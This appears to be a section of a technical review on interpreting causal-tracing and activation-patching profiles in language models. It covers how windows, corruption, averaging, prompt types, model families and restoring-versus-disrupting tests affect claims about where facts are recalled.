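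The third case produces a higher peak than the first, although no layer in it has an effect above 0.03. The fourth case matters most for interpreting two peaks. Thirty layers contribute equally and one, layer 20, works against the answer, but the profile has two broad peaks separated by a valley ten layers wide. Someone who saw only this curve might look for two retrieval steps when the feature to explain is the opposing effect of layer 20.

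In real models, the effects of single layers don't simply add up. Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the result with restoring those layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the middle-layer peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer profile had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

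They suggest two explanations for the extra height. When an experimenter restores only layer 15, the MLP in layer 16 still reads a partly corrupted vector and may add misleading information. A window that covers both layers replaces that output as well. The layers may also do something together that none can do alone, such as raising the answer's score enough to change the prediction. The comparison does not show whether the extra height is an artefact of the intervention, as in the first explanation, or a feature of the model, as in the second.

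Wide windows remain common. Park and Jo used ten-layer windows for MLPs and attention in 2026 because restoring a single layer's output recovered too little of the prediction. That is a legitimate reason. Basu and colleagues likewise needed windows of at least six layers to find any effect at the words of the textual condition in questions with both a visual and a textual condition. Such results locate the effect in a block of layers, but they can't show which layers in the block are responsible, or that all of them are.

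Other researchers have found that a single layer can be enough to show an effect. Using their trained constant, Li and Janson measured effects above 8% for each of attention layers 30, 32 and 34 at the last prompt token of GPT-2 XL, well above the other layers. A five-layer window over the same region would hide the drops at layers 31 and 33. When Guo and colleagues restore single layers in LLaDA-8B, whose profile has two visible peaks, they attribute essentially all of attention's effect to layer 0.

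Lu and colleagues also restored one layer at a time, at the last prompt token. In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901, and the next-best layer raised it by 0.592. In Mixtral, the two best layers, 21 and 19, differed by only 0.038 within a broad band, so restoring single layers does not guarantee a sharp peak. The effect of a single layer can also combine contributions from several components. One expert accounted for 51.4% of the effect of layer 44 in Qwen3, while in Mixtral the effect of layer 19 came from a pair of experts, not the single expert that Lu and colleagues had selected.

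A smoother curve is a poor reason to choose a wide window. *CRAFT* (2026) varies the number of token positions, not layers, restored at once in medical vision-language models. Larger windows sometimes gave smoother curves, which the paper attributes to restoring too much rather than to better localisation.

### Settings to vary before trusting a peak

An experimenter who saves the logits from each run can later calculate probability, logit difference against several rivals, and normalised effects without new runs. Including both a close rival, such as "Portland" for "Seattle", and a distant one, such as "Milan", is helpful because a peak that appears only with the distant rival may reflect the country or the kind of place rather than the specific city.

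Changing the corruption or the window requires a moderate number of new runs. For one token position and one kind of module in a 48-layer model, testing noise and a swap with windows of one, three, five and ten layers gives eight profiles. With ten samples of noise and one swapped subject, these profiles take 2,112 restored runs per prompt, fewer than the 3,360 for a full trace of the Space Needle prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and widening the window only if the single-layer effects are small. Plotting the sum of the single-layer effects next to each windowed profile shows how much of a peak depends on restoring the layers together.

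The experimenter should try more than one replacement when swapping subjects. If a peak appears when a building in Paris replaces the Space Needle but not when a building in Portland does, the restored states probably distinguish countries better than cities. When using noise instead, the experimenter should vary its strength and recompute the whole profile each time. Lu and colleagues varied the noise strength for Qwen3 but kept the layer and expert fixed, so they tested whether a known effect survives but not whether another layer would have a larger effect at some strengths.

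Inserting a state from an unrelated fact is a further check on noise, because any clean vector might help a damaged model. Lu and colleagues inserted their Qwen3 expert's contribution from other facts and found an average effect of −0.032, compared with +0.463 for the matching fact. If the unrelated states had worked equally well, the peak would have reflected general repair of the model.

When a profile has two peaks, the dip between them needs the same checks as the peaks. Two narrow peaks that merge in a ten-layer window may still be real, because the window can't separate layers that close together. If two broad peaks appear only in wide windows, the single-layer profile should be checked first, plotted as a logit difference to show any layer that works against the answer. When noise and swaps give different numbers of peaks, it is better to report both profiles than to choose the clearer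 one, because the difference may show what information about the subject each region carries.

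## Checking whether the peaks hold for single facts, other prompts and other models

Even if both peaks remain when the corruption, measure and window change, they may not appear in the profile of any single fact, because most published profiles are averages over hundreds of prompts. The peaks may also depend on the choice of prompts or model.

### Averages that resemble no single fact

Suppose an experimenter traces 1,000 facts at the last subject token. Half have a single peak at layer 5, and half have a single peak at layer 20. The table gives invented normalised effects at three layers.

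| Facts | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 facts with an early peak | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 500 facts with a late peak | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Mean of these 1,000 facts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mean of 1,000 facts that each have both peaks | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The mean profile of the mixed sample has two peaks, although no single fact's profile does. A sample in which every fact's profile has both peaks produces the same mean. The mean profile therefore can't show whether the model goes through two steps for each fact or uses one of two places depending on the fact.

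Confidence intervals do not solve this. At layer 5, every fact in the mixed sample has an effect of either 0.60 or 0.00, so the standard deviation is 0.30 and the standard error of the mean is 0.30/√1000, or about 0.01. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.32, far above the 0.10 at layer 12. The interval is narrow because the average is estimated precisely, even though no single fact has an effect near 0.30.

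A heat map with one row per fact and one column per layer is more informative. Sorting the rows by the layer with the largest effect puts the mixed sample in two blocks, while facts with both peaks form two stripes that run through every row. A scatter plot of each fact's effect at layer 5 against its effect at layer 20 also works. The mixed sample forms two clusters, at (0.60, 0.00) and (0.00, 0.60), and the facts with both peaks form one at (0.30, 0.30).

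A histogram of each fact's peak layer can't reliably distinguish the mixed sample from one in which every fact has two peaks. If those two peaks are about the same height, noise determines which is higher, and the histogram has two humps in both cases.

Profiles of single facts are noisier than averages, so some will have two peaks by chance. To check for this, the experimenter can find the peaks with half of the noise samples and measure their heights with the other half. The experimenter can then report the share of facts in which both peaks exceed the dip between them by a margin fixed in advance. The effects should be normalised first. Otherwise, facts whose answers lost the most probability will tend to have large effects at both layers, and the peak heights will seem correlated even if the peaks are unrelated.

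Averaging can also hide a second peak. If every fact has two peaks ten layers apart, but the first can fall anywhere between layers 5 and 20, the mean may show one broad hump. This is a realistic concern for GPT-2 XL, because Meng and colleagues' figures suggest that the best MLP window varies between facts. Aligning the profiles at their highest points before averaging could reveal the other peak. The peak at the alignment point would not be evidence of a retrieval step, since aligning noise in the same way also produces one.

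### One fact in several wordings

The traced layer can shift even when the fact stays the same. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper about a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, give these results for GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
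| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |
| "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of" | Seattle | 14 |

These results come from only six prompts about two landmarks. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts but give no figures, and they say the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. All six peaks lie between layers 12 and 20, around the early site that Meng and colleagues found. The results are a reason to distrust a single layer number, but they don't show that the whole site moves. They also don't include the size of the effects at neighbouring layers. If the profile has a flat top, a tiny change in the effects could move its maximum from layer 16 to layer 20.

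Two of the Paris prompts start with the same words, "The Eiffel Tower". Because of the causal mask, GPT-2 XL computes identical clean vectors for those words in both prompts, yet the traced layer is 16 for one and 20 for the other. If both traced states are at the subject, the difference must come from the noise or from how the model uses the subject's vectors at later tokens, not from a different lookup at the subject.

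Benz and colleagues converted intermediate vectors into scores for vocabulary tokens. In the two Seattle prompts ending in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 2 or 3. They think this is probably a direct match between "downtown" and "Seattle", since the early appearance vanished when "downtown" came before the name of the tower. Some of the support for a correct answer can therefore come from the wording of the prompt rather than recall of the fact.

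### Recall, heuristics and guesses

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined how much such shortcuts affect a trace. They sorted prompts into four categories separately for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because one model may recall a fact that another guesses.

| Category | Selection of prompts | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
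| Exact fact recall | Well-known subject; correct answer under at least five wordings; no shortcut detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" (Singapore) |
| Heuristics | Invented subject; same answer under at least five wordings; one kind of shortcut detected | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" (Japan) |
| Guesswork | Little-known subject; plausible answer that appears under only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" (Russia; the correct answer is Berlin) |
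| Generic language modelling | Start of a Wikipedia sentence that does not continue with a capital letter or a number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" (the) |

Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as present under a wording if it was among the model's top three predictions. They estimated how well known a subject was from its Wikipedia page views. They also filtered for three shortcuts: an answer that repeats part of the subject's name, an answer that the name merely suggests, and an answer that the model also favours when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

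They then traced 1,000 prompts from each category. In GPT-2 XL, only exact fact recall produced a clear peak for middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. For guesses and generic text, the strongest effects were in late layers at the last prompt token, where exact recall had a much smaller peak. No position stood out for heuristics, although the subject mattered more than it did for generic text. The two Llama models led to essentially the same conclusions.

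The averaging problem appeared when Saynova and colleagues combined 330 recalled facts, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average had the familiar middle-layer peak at the subject, although 67% of the prompts came from categories that did not clearly show it. When an average has both an early and a late site, the early one may therefore come mainly from recalled facts and much of the late one from guesses. Such an average would not show that the model relies heavily on both sites for a typical prompt.

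Two features of the prompts make the contrast between categories less certain. The 1,322 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts in various wordings, so the 1,000 traced prompts are far from independent. The main profiles also come from the prompts with the highest answer probabilities in each category. The effects at the last token were larger with the lowest-probability prompts, so part of the contrast may reflect the model's confidence.

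The categories can also be hard to distinguish from one prompt's profile, although the profile does carry information about them. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the category from the effects at the first and last subject tokens and the last prompt token. For GPT-2 XL, it was right about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Of 250 exact-recall prompts, it classified 180 correctly and 52 as heuristics.

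These findings also raise doubts about standard test sets. Of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 as possibly answered by heuristics and considered about 478 likely to be exact recall. Both figures are rough. The name filter flags an answer if the model also gives it when asked where the person's name is common, but a model that recalls the person might give the same answer. The filters also miss shortcuts, since GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that no filter flagged. Saynova and colleagues claim only that a mixture of prompt types can reproduce the original results, not that one produced them.

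Some unsuitable prompts are easy to remove before tracing. For 22 of the 1,209 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely. One recurring case ends in "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completes with "Islam". Replacing the subject with a pronoun would reveal many such prompts. Another simple check is to compare the averages before and after normalisation. In the mixed sample, the subject peak was weaker after normalisation because the confident recall prompts no longer dominated the average.

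Memorised phrases produce another pattern in GPT-2 XL. To complete ".co." with "uk", the model only has to reproduce a common string. In an informal comparison of about 40 prompts, restoring the noised token stopped helping and restoring the last token began to help at different layers for different kinds of text. The change came around layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk", around layers 15 to 22 for English phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and around layers 25 to 35 for facts such as "The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff".

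The sample was small, and the model predicted the memorised strings more confidently than the facts, which could explain some of the difference. The noise was about five times as strong as in the original traces, though moderate changes in its strength did not change the pattern. If the difference is real, a test set that mixes phrases with facts could show two peaks for attention at the last token even if each prompt has only one handover. Test sets built from frequent sentences are the most likely to have this problem, because the experimenter may not know which sentences the model has memorised.

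### Early attention in Qwen models

Even with suitable prompts, the type of module behind a peak can differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts with correct predictions. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs had the main effect at the last subject token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, early attention had a larger effect than the MLPs, concentrated around the fourth layer. In other sizes of Qwen, attention and MLPs contributed jointly.

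The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. Those based on Qwen had the early attention effect and the one based on LLaMA did not, so the difference between the two families remained after further training. The split between families is not perfect, however, since early attention also had a sizeable effect in GPT-2 Large.

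A follow-up test suggested a different role for attention. Choe and colleagues restored a clean state but kept one kind of module at its corrupted output in the layers where that module's effect was most concentrated. They measured how much of the restoration's effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss with attention kept corrupted | Loss with MLP kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
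| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates attention's role, because information can take other routes around a disabled attention layer. They also set the module outputs of five adjacent layers to zero at the last subject token. In most Qwen models, doing this to early attention clearly reduced the share of subject-related words among the top 50 predictions. They take this drop as evidence that these attention layers store facts.

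Both results are also consistent with early attention preparing the subject's vector for the MLPs that follow. Restoring the attention output would then help a great deal, and setting it to zero would do a lot of harm. But a restored clean state would already include this preparation, so a corrupted attention output would do little harm after that point. An attention peak followed by an MLP peak would then reflect preparation and lookup rather than two lookups.

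The most obvious form of preparation is joining the tokens of a name. Choe and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in the GPT models, so joining tokens cannot be the whole explanation. MLP size, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary did not explain the pattern either. For instance, LLaMA-3.2-1B uses the same type of attention as Qwen, but its main effect is in the MLPs.

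### Late MLPs in multilingual models

The late site varies too. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 XL with the multilingual models EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5. EuroLLM and XGLM are autoregressive, while mT5 has an encoder, which processes the whole input in both directions, and a decoder, which generates the answer.

EuroLLM, like GPT-2 XL, had an early MLP site at the last subject token. In mT5, the corresponding site covered every encoder layer, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. XGLM had no early MLP site, even for English prompts. This exception is important because XGLM is an ordinary autoregressive model with 7.5 billion parameters, and it correctly predicted 1,812 of the English facts used by Fierro and colleagues.

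In all three multilingual models, MLPs had a strong effect alongside attention at the late site, where Meng and colleagues had found mainly an attention effect. The late site was in almost the same place across languages, so the result does not come from a few unusual languages.

Part of the difference may come from the measure. Fierro and colleagues based their main conclusions on logits, whereas the original traces used probabilities. In EuroLLM, attention at the last subject token looked more important than MLPs at the last prompt token when measured with probabilities, but not with logits. The choice of prompts may also contribute. Fierro and colleagues included every fact that a model predicted correctly, without separating recall from shortcuts. Saynova and colleagues found that guesses in GPT-2 XL showed their strongest effects in late MLPs. Researchers would need to trace the same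 categories of prompt in both kinds of model to tell whether the importance of late MLPs is peculiar to multilingual models.

### Weaker peaks in diffusion models

Park and Jo compared two masked diffusion models with autoregressive models of similar size: LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the readout position, mainly in attention.

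Qwen2.5 and Dream also had a smaller early attention effect. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, so its effect fits Choe and colleagues' finding that models derived from Qwen retain this feature.

Lower confidence could explain the lower subject peaks in the diffusion models, since more confident predictions tend to have higher peaks. In Dream, for example, the peak rose from 33.6% of the lost probability for the least confident third of facts to 52.6% for the most confident third. Park and Jo therefore compared facts with similar clean probabilities. The table shows the peak of the average normalised profile for three of their nine bins.

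| Clean probability | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in all nine bins of each pair, so confidence alone cannot explain the difference. Some bins are small, with only 36 facts for Qwen2.5 and 37 for Dream in the highest one. In each model, the peak stayed in the same region for the least and most confident thirds of facts, so the comparison is not affected by peaks moving with confidence.

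Park and Jo attribute the remaining difference to more distributed recall. Sharp peaks at different layers for different facts would also produce a similar average, and plotting facts individually would distinguish the two explanations. The matched comparison also does not establish whether Gaussian noise affects the two kinds of model differently.

A test without noise supports the location of the early site. Park and Jo set the MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers at the last subject token to zero and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. Across layers, the size of the fall had a rank correlation with the traces of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. Both methods used ten-layer windows, so their agreement confirms the broad region but could not reveal finer peaks within it. Park and Jo describe one region at the subject in LLaDA, whereas Guo and colleagues found two peaks there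 when they restored single layers.

### Features that recur across models

Models that recall facts commonly show an effect at the last subject token in the early or middle layers, though XGLM is a clear exception. A late effect at the readout position is even more common, but it is less informative because the architecture almost guarantees it.

The exact layer, the height of the peak and the share due to attention or MLPs are much less stable. They can't be assumed to carry over from GPT-2 XL to another model, or from one set of prompts to another. Even models in the same family can differ, as GPT-2 Large shows.

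There is far less evidence for two peaks at the same token position than for one site at the subject and another at the readout position. The comparisons between models also rely on averages, so they don't show whether both regions matter for the same fact. Anyone who finds two subject peaks in a new model should first count how many individual facts have both.

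## What a peak can mean

Suppose a peak at the last subject token appears for individual facts and persists when the corruption, measure and wording change. Restoring the state at "le" after layer 15 brings back "Seattle", so this vector was enough to recover the answer in that run. That doesn't show that layer 15 computed anything, because an earlier layer may have looked up the city, or the vector may hold only an intact name that later layers use to look it up.

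Whether restoring a state is enough to recover the answer also depends on what the corrupted run still contains. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of exchanging states between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A restored state may bring back "Germany" only with the help of components that favour country names in general, and these work equally well with either prompt.

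### Carrying and computing

Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there, so restoring a hidden state has an effect from the layer where the information arrives until other positions have read it. Suppose attention finishes assembling the name at "le" in layer 4, and the last prompt token reads from "le" in layer 25. Restoring "le" after any layer from 4 to 24 then brings the answer back, even if layers 5 to 24 contribute nothing. The profile shows a plateau 21 layers wide, produced only by the name's completion in layer 4 and the read in layer 25.

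A lookup inside the plateau would not change the curve. If the MLP in layer 12 retrieves the city, a clean state from layer 11 lets that MLP retrieve it as usual, and a clean state from layer 12 already contains it, so both restore the answer. In a hidden-state profile, a rise usually means that information has arrived from another position, and a fall usually means that other positions have already received the information they use from this one.

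A second peak in a causal-tracing profile doesn't always indicate a second retrieval step. Suppose an autoregressive model has a single-token subject whose hidden-state profile dips at layer 12 and rises again at layer 20. The noise can't reach earlier tokens, so restoring the subject's state at layer 12 also makes all its later states clean. Restoring it at layer 20 produces the same subject states from layer 20 onwards. The two runs therefore differ only in whether other positions read clean or corrupted information from the subject between those layers. If restoring layer 20 has the higher effect, the clean information read in between must have lowered the answer's score, so a lookup at layer 20 can't explain the rise.

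When a name has several tokens, all but the last stay corrupted, so a second rise may also mean that more of the name reached the last token late. In a masked diffusion model, that late information could come from any position.

Profiles of module outputs are more informative, because restoring one MLP output inserts only what that MLP added. But the module may have done something other than a lookup. Meng and colleagues found that early attention at the last subject token stood out more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention weights might store part of the facts, or that models with fewer layers have to gather the subject's name within a layer or two. The second explanation fits GPT-J better than GPT-NeoX, because GPT-J has 28 layers, while GPT-NeoX has 44, close to GPT-2 XL's 48.

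*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in Llama, using questions that combine a weekday, month or hour with a number. For weekdays, exchanging whole states between prompts located the answer at the last token at layer 18. To find out whether the model computed the answer there or copied it from elsewhere, the paper looked for the inputs, which are the number and the starting day. Exchanging that token's state at layer 15 transferred the number 81% of the time, so the number had reached the last token before the answer appeared. The paper concludes that the starting day arrives after the number and that the result forms there around layer 18. Tracing the inputs as well as the answer supports that conclusion better than the answer's profile alone.

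### Three models with the same hidden-state profile

Three invented models show how much a profile can leave open. Each has six layers, numbered 1 to 6, a single-token subject ("Space Needle") and a readout position. The model answers "Seattle" if that city's score at the readout position exceeds 2, the score of its strongest rival. Corrupting the subject reduces the score of "Seattle" to 0. In the clean run, it is 4 in all three models, but they reach it differently:

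- **Model A:** The MLP in layer 2 looks up the city at the subject position and writes 4 units of "Seattle". Attention in layer 4 moves them to the readout position.
- **Model B:** The MLP in layer 2 retrieves the fact that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair. Attention in layer 4 moves this to the readout position, where the MLP in layer 5 looks up the fair's location and adds 4 units of "Seattle".
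- **Model C:** The MLP in layer 2 looks up the city but writes only 1 unit of "Seattle". Attention in layer 4 moves it to the readout position, where the MLP in layer 5 amplifies whatever city it receives, here by adding 3 units.

Model B performs two lookups, and A and C perform one each. In the table, 1 means the restoration brings back the answer "Seattle", and 0 means it doesn't. Layer 0 is the embedding.

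| What was restored | Models | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, subject | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden state, readout | A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP output, subject | A, B, C | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP output, readout | A | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP output, readout | B, C | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

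The hidden-state profiles are identical in all three models. At the subject, the effect lasts through the state after layer 3, which attention in layer 4 reads. At the readout position, it begins once that attention has written the result there. These profiles don't show the lookup in layer 2 or the work in layer 5. The attention profile is also the same in every model, with a single effect at the readout position in layer 4.

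The MLP profiles distinguish A from B and C, because only B and C depend on the MLP in layer 5, but they don't distinguish B from C. In both of those models, restoring the output of layer 2 triggers the rest of the computation, and restoring the output of layer 5 directly supplies enough of "Seattle".

If we measured scores instead of answers, one entry would change. Restoring layer 5 in model C would recover 3 of the 4 units, or 0.75, compared with 1 in model B. But a version of B whose first lookup also gave "Seattle" 1 unit of direct support, leaving 3 for the second, would show 0.75 too, so we can't tell from the height of the peak which model produced it.

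The same ambiguity can occur within a single profile. Suppose both MLPs are at the subject position, in layers 1 and 3, with attention still in layer 4. The subject's MLP profile then has peaks at layers 1 and 3 and a dip at layer 2, whether the later MLP performs a second lookup or only amplifies the result of the first. The hidden-state profile stays flat up to layer 3.

### Telling a lookup from an amplifier

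Separating B from C requires intervening on a route through the model. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) contrasts this with intervening on single components, or nodes. Ordinary patching lets a restored state influence everything downstream, while path patching lets it influence only chosen components and keeps the others as they were.

Heimersheim and Nanda use this method to distinguish mediation from amplification, which look the same under ordinary patching. In mediation, one component affects the output only through a second. In amplification, the first component also affects the output directly, and the second strengthens or weakens its signal.

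For the toy models, the experimenter starts from the corrupted run and inserts the clean output of the MLP in layer 2. The MLP in layer 5 keeps its output from the corrupted run, so its output doesn't change. In model B, the information about the World's Fair reaches the readout position, but nothing turns it into a city, and the score of "Seattle" stays at 0. In model C, the score rises to 1. Neither model answers "Seattle", because 1 is below the threshold, so the experimenter has to look at the score rather than the answer.

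In a real model, the result would be less clear-cut. The first lookup might retrieve the fact that the tower is American, which would raise the score of "Seattle" even if a second lookup had not yet found the city. It would also raise the scores of "Portland" and "Chicago", so comparing "Seattle" with other American cities would help distinguish this case from amplification.

The meaning of a peak also depends on what the experimenter inserts. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers, warns that replacing a whole residual state may transfer several properties at once. A clean state from the readout position could carry the tower's name, the fair and the city together. Inserting a single MLP output narrows what is transferred, although one MLP can also write several facts.

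### Restoring and disrupting

Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run. The reverse experiment puts corrupted states into a clean run and measures how much this weakens the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first "denoising" and the second "noising", but "restoring" and "disrupting" are clearer here because causal tracing itself uses noise.

Restoring a state in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while disrupting it in the clean run tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. The two tests can give opposite results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that takes input from components A and B (unrelated to the toy models). C needs both inputs intact in the AND case but only one in the OR case.

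| Circuit | Restore A or B alone | Disrupt A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| C needs either A or B | Answer returns | No effect |

Restoring or disrupting C itself has an effect in both cases. In the AND case, a causal trace misses both inputs because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. In the OR case, it finds both, although the model needs only one of them. A step can therefore be necessary without producing a peak, and two clear peaks may belong to alternative routes. Self-repair, in which a later component makes up for a disabled one, can produce the OR pattern.

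The disagreement has a simple mathematical form. Let Y(x, m) be the score of the answer when the prompt is x and the chosen component has the value it takes on prompt m. Then

restoring effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

disrupting effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

If a correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, restoring A has an effect of 0 in the AND case and 1 in the OR case, while corrupting A has an effect of 1 in the AND case and 0 in the OR case. The two effects are equal if the component contributes the same amount regardless of what the rest of the model is doing, so any difference between them measures an interaction with the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) also treats the two operations as different estimators, one with the corrupted input as its baseline and the other with the clean input.

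*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, the ADDER, to AND and OR. In its analysis, both restoring and disrupting recover complete ADDERs, but restoring can't recover complete ANDs and disrupting can't recover complete ORs. Causal tracing works by restoring, so we should expect profiles from causal tracing alone to have systematic gaps, even with perfect measurements.

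Recalling facts about named subjects involves many AND cases, because a name often identifies its subject only when all its tokens are present. Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" is a small example. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". When random words replace the prompt, disrupting identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but restoring identifies only the neuron's output, because that output was computed from both words in the clean run and already includes the head's contribution.

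Even so, combining the two tests doesn't distinguish toy model B from toy model C. In both models, the MLPs in layers 2 and 5 are each sufficient to restore the answer and necessary to keep it. An amplifier can be necessary without adding information, so showing that the MLPs at both peaks are necessary doesn't establish the two-lookup claim.

### The severed-MLP test

Meng and colleagues tried to separate carrying from computing in GPT-2 XL. To find out how much of the effect at the last subject token depended on later MLPs, they repeated the trace with those MLPs unable to respond:

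1. They ran the model on the corrupted subject and stored the MLP outputs at the last subject token.
2. They started another corrupted run and restored the clean hidden state h(i, l) at that token.
3. In the layers after l, they replaced the MLP outputs at that token with the stored corrupted ones. Attention worked as usual.

After the restoration, the next state at the token was therefore

h(i, l) + a(i, l+1) + m′(i, l+1)

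where m′ is the MLP output from the corrupted run. If the restored state already contained what later positions needed, cutting off the MLPs should have made little difference. If the MLPs still had to process it, the effect should have disappeared.

When Meng and colleagues cut off the MLPs, states in the lowest layers lost their effect over the 1,000 facts, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. They published the comparison as curves and placed the change at about layer 18, where they also went on to edit facts. The peak at layer 15 is slightly earlier, so part of its effect probably still depended on the MLPs above it. When they cut off attention instead, they saw no such transition.

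This is stronger evidence than the original peak, because it shows that MLPs at the subject are needed to get from the name to the answer. But it doesn't show what those MLPs do. If the test were applied at the subject position in toy models A, B and C, the states after layers 0 and 1 would lose their effect in all three, and those after layers 2 and 3 would keep it. This correctly identifies layer 2, but the MLP there retrieves the city in A and C and the World's Fair in B. A fourth model, in which layer 2 only combines the parts of the name and layer 5 does the only lookup, would also pass the test.

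Another problem is that the frozen outputs come from a noisy name and may push the model towards a wrong answer. A state restored after layer 5 is followed by 42 corrupted MLP outputs, and one restored after layer 30 by only 17. This could be part of the reason early states lose more of their effect. Cutting off attention is a useful control because it creates the same imbalance, but corrupted attention and MLP outputs may do different amounts of damage. A similar test by Choe and colleagues suggests that the contrast between the modules is real but not absolute. In GPT-2 XL, corrupted attention also removed part of the effect, though less than half as much as corrupted MLPs did.

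In their supplement, Meng and colleagues show that some individual facts fit the average pattern and others don't. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and the last subject token, "Electric", mattered little. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which suggests that the model may have guessed from the title instead of recalling the person. Cutting off the MLPs at the last subject token reveals little about a fact that the model retrieves or guesses at an earlier token.

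### From an effect to a claim

A paper's wording can obscure the inference from a restored answer to a claim about retrieval. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) divides claims about model internals into three levels. Claims of association concern what activations predict, claims of intervention concern what happens when an experimenter changes them, and counterfactual claims concern what a particular output would have been under different conditions. Activation patching provides evidence at the intervention level. It supports the claim that changing a state changes the answer on the tested prompts, but not the claim that the state is "the mechanism" or "stores" the fact.

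They also ask which explanations the available evidence can't distinguish, and call such a set an equivalence class. For the toy models, a hidden-state profile leaves A, B and C in one class, and an MLP profile separates only A from the others. A larger sample of facts would make these profiles more precise, but models in the same class predict the same curves, so only a different intervention can separate them.

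Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common the gap between evidence and wording is. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The share fell to 47.0% when they treated conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", more leniently.

These percentages are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations. Seven language models then classified the claims independently and agreed only moderately about the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample included only three papers on locating knowledge, too few to estimate how often claims based on causal tracing are too strong. The coding also relied on literal wording, so "encodes" counted as a strong claim even if the researchers meant only that a classifier could extract the information.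 Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns the wording of claims and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

Their standard for necessity is debatable. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that requires a model of what stays fixed, and regard testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, as a practical step towards establishing it. But a language model's forward pass is normally deterministic, so for a single prompt the experimenter can disrupt a state, run the rest of the network and see whether the answer disappears. If it does, that seems to be good evidence that the state was necessary under that disruption. Generalising to other disruptions or prompts, or claiming that no other route exists, requires more evidence.

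The abstract of Meng and colleagues' paper describes steps in the middle MLPs that "mediate factual predictions", which the traces support directly. It later says these MLPs play a role in "storing factual associations", a claim that also relies on experiments that changed the model's weights. If a paper presents only a causal-tracing profile, readers should treat "stores" or "retrieves" as a hypothesis about the peak.

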